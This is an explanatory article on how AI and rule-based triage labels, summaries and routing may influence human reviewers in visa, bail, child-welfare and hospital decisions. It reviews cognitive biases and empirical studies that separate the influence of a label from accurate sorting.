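# How AI triage of cases influences the human reviewers who decide them

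## What is AI triage, and what does it leave to the human reviewer?

AI triage is the use of software to sort cases by urgency, risk or type before anyone decides them. The word triage comes from emergency medicine, where a nurse works out who needs a doctor first. Visa offices, benefits agencies and insurers now use AI triage, usually because they receive more cases than their staff can read promptly. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began sorting online visitor-visa applications from China and India this way in 2018 and extended the method to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026) describes plans in Germany to use AI on asylum decisions, visa applications and residence permits.

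A person normally still signs the decision. The dispute is about how much deciding remains for that person to do.

"AI" is used loosely here to cover both statistical models that find patterns in thousands of past decisions and fixed lists of rules that staff wrote by hand. IRCC uses both kinds, while a British minister, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), denied that the UK's visitor-visa routing tool uses AI at all. It makes sense to consider both, since the difference may be small for the official who receives the sorted file. A category looks much the same on the screen whether it comes from a model or a rulebook.

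### One application, from arrival to decision

Rosa Quispe, an invented applicant, is a dental nurse in Peru who wants to spend three weeks with her sister abroad. She fills in an online form, uploads her bank statements and a letter from her employer, and pays the fee.

Software checks Rosa's answers against its rules and marks her file "complex" because she has never travelled abroad and a large sum entered her account a fortnight ago. This mark is the label, meaning the category, colour or score that triage attaches to a case. If she had travelled abroad a few times, her file might have been labelled "routine", and in some systems software would then have approved part of her application. Instead, the system passes her case to a person to decide, which is called referral (computer scientists call it deferral). It also sends the file to a queue for senior officers who apply extra scrutiny.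 Sending a sorted case to a particular queue, grade of staff or level of scrutiny is called routing.

A second tool condenses Rosa's documents into half a page. The summary mentions the deposit but omits a line in her covering letter explaining that she had sold her motorbike. The file then goes to an officer with a target of sixty files a day, or eight minutes each. It happens to sit between two applications with forged payslips.

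This officer is the reviewer, the person who formally decides a case after triage, whatever their job title. He has decision authority, the formal power to decide a case whether or not he follows the AI's suggestion. He can grant Rosa's visa, refuse it or ask her for more papers. Nothing happens to her application until he acts, so the arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning a person must act before an automated process takes effect.

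Rosa is fictional, but her route is close to a real one. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes how the department handles applications for visitor records, which let people already in Canada extend their stay. A tool first determines whether an application needs a full review. Complex applications go straight to an officer. The tool approves eligibility for routine ones, and an officer then runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and may overturn the tool's approval. Other IRCC tools only sort applications. They assess what expertise each file requires, group it with similar files and generate notes for the officer who will take it. For example, an easy study-permit file might come from an applicant under 21 with complete documents and nothing adverse on record.

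"Human in the loop" covers very different jobs. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to oversight of AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) describe a range from a plain yes or no on the AI's recommendation to arrangements in which the person works with the software interactively. They add that reviewers need time and support to analyse the AI's decisions and overturn them. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, warns that "human presence does not automatically constitute effective oversight". Rosa's officer has full authority over her case, but eight minutes and half a page may not be enough for him to use it.

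### Where triage can act on the officer

There are at least six points at which the sorting could affect what Rosa's officer does:

- Triage determines which cases reach him, because he never weighs an application that software has already approved or sent elsewhere.
- The label comes before the evidence, so he opens Rosa's bank statements already knowing that her file is "complex".
- The summary selects among her facts, and if he relies on it he will not learn about the motorbike.
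- The surrounding cases give him a standard of comparison, and after a morning of forged payslips an honest one may look doubtful.
- Routing fixes how much time and seniority the file gets, since each queue has its own targets and its own grade of staff.
- Triage can also determine which decisions a colleague checks afterwards, and an officer who expects a check on one kind of decision has a reason to avoid making it.

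Some uses of AI probably influence the outcome of a case much more than others. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks the possible uses of AI in American unemployment claims by their probable influence on the outcome. Basic automation and text recognition rank lowest, followed by summarising and translating documents, checking draft decisions for errors, and clustering similar cases to set the order in which an adjudicator takes them. Flagging claims as suspected fraud ranks much higher, below only preliminary decisions and fully automatic ones.

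The authors based this ordering on judgement rather than measurements, and their low ranking of summaries is open to challenge. An asylum claim may depend entirely on one detail from an interview. The British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the Home Office's AI tools can "filter, reframe or omit facts" relevant to a decision. A summary that omits the decisive fact could matter more than a fraud flag that the officer can see and question.

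An institution can also block the influence of triage at one of the six points without addressing the others. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's official impact assessment of its visitor-visa triage, in which the department undertakes that officers will not know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. If that holds in practice, it strongly protects against the influence of the label. It does not change the mix of cases in the queue or the time available for each, and an officer who works the same queue every day can presumably guess what kind of file ends up there. The paper also finds that the assessment gives little detail on how routing affects the processing of applications.

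### Four biases that could carry the influence

Anchoring is adjusting too little from the first piece of information received. A buyer who sees a used car advertised at 9,000 dollars tends to offer more than one who sees the same car at 7,000, even if both know that asking prices are inflated. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for the exact percentage. People who had seen 65 gave an estimate of 45 percent, and people who had seen 10 gave 25. Their paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, calls such shortcuts "highly economical and usually effective". An officer who starts from a well-made risk score will usually reach a sensible decision, but may adjust too little when the score is wrong.

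Framing is when the way facts are presented changes how people judge them. Mince labelled "90% lean" sells better than the same mince labelled "10% fat". Rosa's summary could be worded as "meets seven of nine criteria" or "fails two of nine", and the officer would have the same information either way.

Automation bias is following a machine's output despite other evidence that should have changed the decision, as when a driver trusts the satnav and goes past a "road closed" sign. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition that separates omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, someone acts on a machine's mistaken instruction.

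Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for or believe evidence that fits an existing belief and to neglect evidence against it. For example, someone who has decided that a new neighbour is rude remembers when the neighbour slammed a door but forgets when the neighbour lent them a ladder.

A single label could trigger anchoring, framing, automation bias and confirmation bias, so they are easy to confuse. Anchoring requires only a starting value, even a meaningless number from a wheel. Framing requires only a change in wording, with no new information. Automation bias requires the advice to come from an automated system, so it would not include an officer deferring to a colleague who had written "complex" on Rosa's file. Confirmation bias can begin with a belief from any source, and it affects what the officer looks for afterwards.

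*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also distinguishes between confirmation bias, in which a clinician gives too much weight to evidence for the presumed diagnosis, and automation bias, in which the clinician accepts the machine's guidance and stops looking. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's output indicates that a case is normal. In visa decisions, a "complex" label might lead the officer to search Rosa's bank statements for further oddities, while a "routine" label might mean that he hardly opens them. Because these behaviours are opposites, a remedy for one need not help with the other.

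### Wrong in both directions

An application that the software flags as suspect is a positive. If Rosa is what she claims to be, a nurse who will visit her sister and go home, the flag on her file is a false positive. If the deposit was a loan to make her bank balance look larger and she intends to stay after her visa expires, marking her application "routine" would be a false negative.

The form and the bank statements could be identical in both stories, and the software has no access to the truth about Rosa. Tuning alone therefore cannot remove both errors. A stricter rule about recent deposits would catch more people who borrowed the money, but also more people who sold a motorbike.

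The officer can still correct a wrong label. If he reads the covering letter and grants the visa, the false positive only delays Rosa, but if he refuses because the file looked bad from the start, she loses the visit. The false negative is harder for him to correct, because he has little reason to look closely at a file labelled "routine" and his queue may leave him little time to do so.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that suggests how much can depend on whether the software is right. Participants wrote prescriptions with the help of software alerts. Correct alerts cut their errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without software. These figures should not be applied to visa work, which differs from prescribing, but they show that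 the same tool can both help and harm the same kind of user. That makes it hard to give a single verdict on triage.

Another, subtler mistake is to read "complex" as "probably refuse". The label means that the file needs more work, not that the applicant is suspect. IRCC notes that officers approve most of the visitor-record applications that its tool does not class as routine.

### What institutions and critics each start from

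Institutions maintain that triage assigns work and does not affect the decision. IRCC says its sorting gets files to officers with the right skills "without influencing their decisions", and that its tools never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) forbids staff from letting routing influence the outcome.

The practical case for sorting is strong. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that eligibility assessment of routine files is 87% faster with the system, which can help someone get a visa in time for a wedding. Any fair criticism of triage has to compare it with the way cases are actually handled without it, not with an unhurried expert who reads every page. Martin and colleagues point out that American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time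 before the pandemic and fewer than 60% once applications surged. Nearly half of food assistance denials in 2022 were either decided incorrectly by a person or lacked proper notice.

Critics argue that an officer can have full authority over a decision and still have little left to decide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office told WIRED that its asylum tools "do not make decisions on claims". But Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) argues that the tools shape the information the caseworker sees, and that a human signature at the end "does not address this". Ji's *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person may stay responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes "attention, confidence, and responsibility"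 in ways that shape the judgement.

Some of the critics' claims rest more on professional experience than on measurement. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers who see a high-risk flag start looking for reasons to refuse. She cites internal figures suggesting they spend under two minutes on each temporary-resident application, a quarter of the time Rosa's invented officer has. But in thousands of cases, she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times. That could mean the flags rarely reach officers, or that officers rarely write down what swayed them.

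The institutions' position also has a weakness. When IRCC's tool approves a routine applicant's eligibility, it makes part of the decision, though an officer can reverse it. Even if a tool can only approve, applicants are treated unequally when software approves some and others must persuade a busy officer. The distinction between sorting and deciding also affects whether a tool needs an impact assessment. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a tool that neither makes nor recommends a decision doesn't need one, and the department places its study-permit triage in that group. If sorting does influence officers, the exemption allows tools to affect decisions without anyone having to assess that influence.

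Rosa's case could support either side. If her officer would have refused the same papers under any label, in any queue and with an hour to read them, then triage only moved her file. If he would have granted the visa had the file arrived marked "routine", then triage helped decide her case, even though only his name is on the refusal.

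## How can influence on reviewers be told apart from accurate sorting?

Suppose a visa office refuses far more of the applications that triage marks red than of those it marks green. The refusal rates alone cannot show whether the colour sways officers or the sorting is accurate. If 40% of red applicants and 4% of green ones are truly ineligible, an officer who made no mistakes and never saw the colours would refuse those same percentages, producing a gap of 36 percentage points without any influence from the label.

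### Splitting the gap

The missing figure is how often officers would have refused the red files if those same files had arrived with a green label.

Let Y(R) be the decision on a case that carries a red label and Y(G) the decision on the same case under a green one, with a refusal counting as 1 and a grant as 0. E stands for an average, and the letter after the bar shows which group of files the average covers. So E[Y(R)|R] is the actual refusal rate for red files, and E[Y(G)|R] is the rate for those same files had they all arrived green. Subtracting E[Y(G)|R] from the observed gap and adding it back gives:

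E[Y(R)|R] − E[Y(G)|G] = (E[Y(G)|R] − E[Y(G)|G]) + E[Y(R) − Y(G)|R]

The part in round brackets compares red files with green files under the same label, so it reflects only the case mix, meaning the real differences between the cases placed in different categories. The last term compares the red files with themselves to give the label effect, which is the change in the decision on a case when only its label changes.

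Here are two invented offices, each with 1,000 red and 1,000 green files:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, red files with their red label | 46% | 46% |
| Refusal rate, green files with their green label | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal rate, red files had they arrived green | 38% | 15% |
| Case-mix part of the gap | 33 points | 10 points |
| Label effect | 8 points | 31 points |

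Both offices would publish the same 41-point gap. They differ only in the third row, which no office can observe directly because each file arrives with only one label.

A large label effect isn't necessarily harmful. Say 400 of the 1,000 red applicants are ineligible in both offices. Without the label, officers in the second office would have refused only 150 people, so they would have let through at least 250 who should have been refused. Most or even all of the 310 refusals that the label adds could then be correct. The decomposition measures how much the label influences decisions on red files, but not whether it improves them. It also doesn't measure how a red label would affect a strong application that triage had marked green, where the effect might be larger or smaller.

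Comparing red and green files with the same age, income and travel history can't reliably fill in the third row, because officers also respond to things that no database holds. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that human decision-makers probably bring in unobserved factors, such as a caseworker's discretion or information missing from administrative records. Rosa's covering letter about the motorbike would be one. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which similar cases received different labels for reasons unrelated to the cases.

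### Assigning labels by lot

The most direct method is to assign the label at random. Files labelled red and green then have the same mix of cases on average, so any remaining difference in decisions comes from the label. The obvious objection is that real people would receive labels that the researchers know to be unfavourable.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested for influence separately from accurate sorting at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of one to ten. They randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications, so no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse.

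Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but almost all of that rise came from differences among the applicants rather than from the score's influence on reviewers. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence against a large label effect at that university, though weaker than it first looks. The data rule out effects above roughly one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still change their chances by a quarter. Nearly half of the disagreements were also by a single step on the scale, which is much smaller than a change from red to green. Lee and colleagues add that officers may have ignored the score, or relied on it but discounted small differences,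 and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where attention should go, and no score changed the review process an applicant went through.

Other trials randomise whether the reviewer sees any score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports one from four Utah counties, where judges set bail from paper files without a hearing, much as a visa officer works. Bail is money that an arrested person must put up to leave jail before trial. In 52.7% of the cases decided without the risk score, the judge demanded cash although the instrument's recommendation, which the judge didn't see, was release. The figure was 46.1% when judges saw the score and recommendation. So the advice seems to have moved some decisions towards release, though judges still often rejected it. An earlier trial of the same instrument in Dane County, Wisconsin,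 found little overall impact on decisions, according to Lee and colleagues.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Where nobody has run an experiment, a cut-off score can sometimes be used to estimate a label's influence on reviewers. If software labels everyone with 14 points or more "high risk", people with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike but carry different labels. A sudden change in reviewers' decisions at 14 points would suggest that the label influenced them. This assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off, which is often untrue in triage, since the same cut-off may send the file to another queue with less time per case. The method also gives no information about cases far from the cut-off.

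Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a cut-off of this sort in Kentucky. Court staff scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 points and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (up to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges require no money for release in low and moderate cases. The scoring stayed the same, so Albright could study the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had.

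Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the change in June 2011, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The rate then rose by 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed at that time for only one group, which is a strong assumption because the bill was about 150 pages long. Albright dropped the offences for which the bill told police to stop making arrests, but she could not rule out every other change of this kind.

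She therefore also compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant release without money just below the line than just above it. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because the risk label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the line, and prior felony convictions were more common above it. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

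The estimate also had to be corrected because the law obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously skipped. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of earlier cases, and adjusting for the rest puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 points on these terms, so the recommendation increased such releases by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

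A smaller result in the same paper is closer to the effect of a triage label. After June 2011, the recommendation was the same on both sides of the line between "low" and "moderate", but judges were still 9.9 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to people just on the "low" side. If nothing else changes at that line, the label itself caused the difference.

### Advice as a shield from blame

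Albright argues that advice can matter even to judges who already know the risk level, because it changes how much blame they face for a mistake. A judge who releases someone without bail may face public anger if that person is arrested again. People seldom blame a judge for demanding bail, because nobody can show that a person who stayed in jail would have behaved well outside. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to the recommendation and avoid part of the blame for a rearrest.

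Albright argues that if recommendations only conveyed information, the law should have changed nothing, because the recommendation followed mechanically from a risk level that judges could already hear. Her best test uses people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

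This is strong evidence against the information theory, but it doesn't establish that blame is the reason. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and some may simply have accepted the default. Others may have thought the legislature was entitled to set the standard. Telling these motives apart would require evidence about the judges' reasoning.

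If the blame theory is right, it should also work in reverse. An officer who grants a visa to someone labeled "high risk" is more exposed to blame than one who grants it to the same person without a label. Albright's support for this side is an anecdote about a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail, contrary to his risk assessment, went on to kill. An officer could respond to the risk of blame without believing the label, so training officers to doubt the software would not necessarily help.

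An average can also hide who benefits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) summarises earlier work on Kentucky in which Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### A fault that showed the wrong scores

Software faults sometimes create natural experiments. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The staff decide which reports to "screen in", meaning send for investigation. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the system also showed a flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

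The county then discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some scores that were too low and others that were too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports from after the launch.

The tool changed decisions. Of the reports that qualified for a flag, workers screened in 58% before the launch and 71% afterwards, although the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of reports displayed with a flag, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

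People often cite this study as proof that humans catch the machine's errors, and the figures for scores that were too low support that. The 57% is harder to interpret. It shows that workers noticed something different about the wrongly flagged families, but the flag may still have affected them. To find out, we would need to know how many of the same families the workers would have screened in without it.

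In their 2022 paper, Fogliato and colleagues found that a case's features partly predicted how far off its score would be, so the errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. That would explain the workers' behaviour even if they had no skill at spotting faulty scores, though they would still have been responding to something other than the displayed number.

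To check, the researchers looked at whether the county later offered the family services or reopened an earlier case. Among families screened in, those with wrongly low scores were more likely to have one of these outcomes, which suggests that the workers had been right about them. Workers also seemed to screen in more of the families with wrongly displayed flags, but fewer of those families turned out to need services. This hints at automation bias when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval, but the finding rests on 41 cases and could be due to chance.

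Later outcomes are also an incomplete check, because correct answers are known only for cases someone chose to examine. This is called the selective labels problem. The county learned nothing comparable about families whose reports it screened out. A visa office has the same problem, since an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to go home on time. The check also works only if the triage label didn't influence whoever produced the outcome. If a social worker offers services because the score was high, that outcome isn't independent evidence that the score was accurate.

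Unlike many reviewers, the hotline staff heard the call themselves, could open the original records when the score was wrong, and in many cases had learned the job before the tool existed. An officer who receives a half-page summary has much less information to help them catch a mistake. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An average across all scores could therefore understate the influence of a label like "high risk".

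### Reviewers change as they see more labels

Most of these designs assume that the label on Rosa's file affects only Rosa's case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives three reasons why a judge's response to a label may also depend on earlier cases. A judge who rarely sees a score may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently. One who sees too many "high risk" warnings may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who has watched the software make mistakes may stop trusting it.

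In trials that switch the score on and off from case to case, seeing scores in some cases may affect how reviewers decide the others. In Dane County, a single judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. The judge had still been reading scores all along while deciding the odd-numbered ones, so showing scores in every case might have had a larger effect than the one measured. The Utah trial is open to a similar doubt, because it randomised defendants while the same judges decided both kinds of case. Lee and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their officers saw a score on every application.

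Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They treat a tool's overall effect as the sum of an immediate effect, which comes from first encountering the tool, and a habituation effect, which is the further change that comes with repeated use. For example, a fraud flag might raise the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points among officers who are new to it and check it carefully. If the gain is only 2 points among officers who have used it for three months and now accept its flags without checking, the habituation effect is a loss of 8 points, which a one-day experiment would miss.

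They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. This comparison would show whether officers forget how to read a bank statement while the software does it for them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these by randomising the decision-makers. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at staggered times. This reduces precision, because an office that handles 20,000 files may have only forty officers to randomise. The office would also have to let some officers work without labels for months, which it may be reluctant to do if it introduced triage to clear a backlog.

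## Does a label change how a reviewer judges the same case?

The closest field evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses do the triage without AI. In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the triage nurse fills in a short field called "Patient Visit Reason" before the doctor arrives. For a breathless patient with a history of heart failure, one nurse might write "SOB" (shortness of breath) and another "SOB/CHF" (adding congestive heart failure).

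Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, tested whether doctors act differently when the nurse's note mentions heart failure. They examined 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018 by people with diagnosed heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure was therefore a plausible explanation in every case, whatever the nurse wrote. A pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung, was also plausible, but a doctor has to order tests to find one.

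The figures below adjust for differences in the patients' health and compare visits to the same doctor:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tests for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor orders a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Doctor diagnoses a clot during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
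| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for a clot about a third less often and looked for heart failure more often, as would be expected if the note redirected their search.

However, the nurses did not mention heart failure at random. Patients whose note mentioned it had on average been ill for longer and had fewer warning signs of a clot, such as a racing heart or recent cancer, so doctors might have been right to test them less. If these patients had been at lower risk, fewer clots should have been discovered over the following month, but Ly and colleagues found no such difference (last row). Given the uncertainty in their data, the risk could have been about a fifth lower, which still looks too small a difference to justify a one-third drop in testing.

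The count leaves out clots that nobody found, which is the selective labels problem again. A complete count would probably make the doctors look worse, because undiscovered clots are more likely among the patients they tested less.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Only 4.1% of the notes, from about 4,400 visits, mentioned heart failure. Before adjustment, the doctors diagnosed a clot during roughly two of those visits, compared with about ten expected at the other group's rate. Ly and colleagues conclude that the label was associated with delayed diagnosis, but they don't know whether the delay hurt anyone, and they think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnoses overall.

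They also offer another explanation, which they cannot rule out, that the doctor may be responding to the patient rather than to the note. A patient who believes his heart is causing trouble again will tell both the nurse, who writes it down, and the doctor. Doctors would still be reacting to a cue that apparently had no bearing on the risk of a clot. But the difference matters for triage, because if the patient's own account persuades the doctor, hiding the note would change nothing.

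Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's general symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. The equivalent for Rosa would be the note "large recent deposit, no earlier travel" instead of the word "complex".

### Dice, diseases and replications

Laboratory experiments establish cause and effect but are less realistic. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune moved participants' estimates about African countries, but the participants didn't have to act on those estimates. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tried something similar with people whose work involves criminal sentencing.

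In one experiment, 52 German legal professionals read the file of a shoplifting case, and each rolled a pair of dice to determine the sentence, in months, that the prosecutor demanded. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants who rolled 3 then gave an average of 5.3 months on probation, while those who rolled 9 gave 7.8. They had every reason to know that the number was meaningless, because they had rolled the dice themselves.

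The classic framing experiment is also by Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% did when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die".

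Anchoring and framing have both replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The anchoring effect was at least as strong as in the original work. The framing effect was also clearly present, but at around half its original size.

Klein's results only partly support the dice experiment. Klein's volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, whereas the legal professionals had a case file that could have anchored them instead of the dice, and there were only 52 of them. Visa decisions also differ from prison sentences. A sentence is a number, so another number can pull it up or down, whereas a visa decision is a yes or a no, and Rosa's label, "complex", isn't a point on any scale. A risk score of 82 out of 100 is more like the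 dice roll because it is also a number.

The framing result applies more directly to triage, because every summary has to be worded in some way. An officer who reads "fails two of nine criteria" is in much the same position as someone who reads that 400 people will die.

### Officials who receive a prediction

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people defer to algorithms in public administration. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

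In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from a machine or a person again made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes about a group.

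The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials wary. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Civil servants may instead be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or the earlier result may have overstated the effect.

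This work compared a machine's advice with a person's, and the result counts against a special deference to machines. People sometimes cite it as evidence that officials are not swayed by algorithms, but the difference would still have been zero if participants had followed both kinds of advice slavishly. The label effect therefore remains open, since Rosa's officer might react to "complex" in the same way whether software or a colleague had written it.

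Selective adherence, if real, would make the effect of a label differ between groups of applicants. Officers could accept red labels for one nationality and ignore them for another, even if the average effect across all applicants was close to zero. The Kentucky bail records suggest a similar pattern, since judges there overrode lenient risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

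### Professionals with a fair or an unfair adviser

The largest of these experiments on working professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Germany and Italy to test whether human oversight corrects an AI that discriminates.

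The team first had 528 volunteers do a timed addition task and play a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to return. It then trained two AIs on the results. The "generic" AI's inputs included gender and nationality, and it graded men and Germans higher. The "fair" AI ignored both. Each professional saw twelve pairs of these volunteers and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to, with advice from the fair AI, advice from the generic AI, or no advice. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and paid them according to how well a volunteer they chose had performed.

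The professionals mostly decided independently of the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The grades still had some influence after the team controlled for the applicants' visible characteristics.

Bankers and recruiters did worse by ignoring the AI's advice. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 109.8 points on a loan of 100, almost the same as bankers with no AI, but would have got 119.8 by following every recommendation. Recruiters hired people who solved an average of 59.9 sums, while the AI's picks solved 64.8. Without AI, neither group did significantly better than if it had chosen at random.

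*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, therefore describes the professionals as subject to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Critics of triage usually fear the opposite. The public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), can easily give another impression. It correctly reports that overseers are "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI, but they were not very likely to follow either.

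The influence was weak, but it still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, male professionals favoured men. The generic AI also made Italian applicants less likely to be picked. The fair AI did not change German professionals' preference for German applicants.

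It is harder to say whether this amounts to selective adherence. The conference paper concludes that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its bias matched their preferences. But a recruiter who prefers Germans will agree with an AI that favors Germans even if she never looks at its grades. To show selective adherence, a study would need to find that the advice itself influences such a recruiter more than it influences others. For gender, the generic AI did seem to influence men more than women. For nationality, the 2025 report states in one place that the AI influenced Italians more and in another that it influenced Germans more. Across the whole sample, professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. It seems safer to conclude that the AI's bias and the professionals' own bias both affected the result, without one clearly amplifying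 the other.

Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and those given the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair as the others rated theirs. If the same is true of visa officers, asking them won't show whether labels influence their decisions.

The experiment differed from work in an office that triages cases. The professionals chose between two strangers described by six attributes, all shown on one screen, and got no feedback on whether their earlier choices were good. In follow-up interviews with thirteen of them, participants said they lacked guidance on when to override the AI and would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An officer whose employer built the triage system might see following it as part of the job.

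### Suggestions that people can check

Researchers have more recently tested which wrong suggestions get past a human checker. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. The original table was on the screen each time.

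Participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that looked like typing mistakes, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules on what counts as an emission, they caught 31%.

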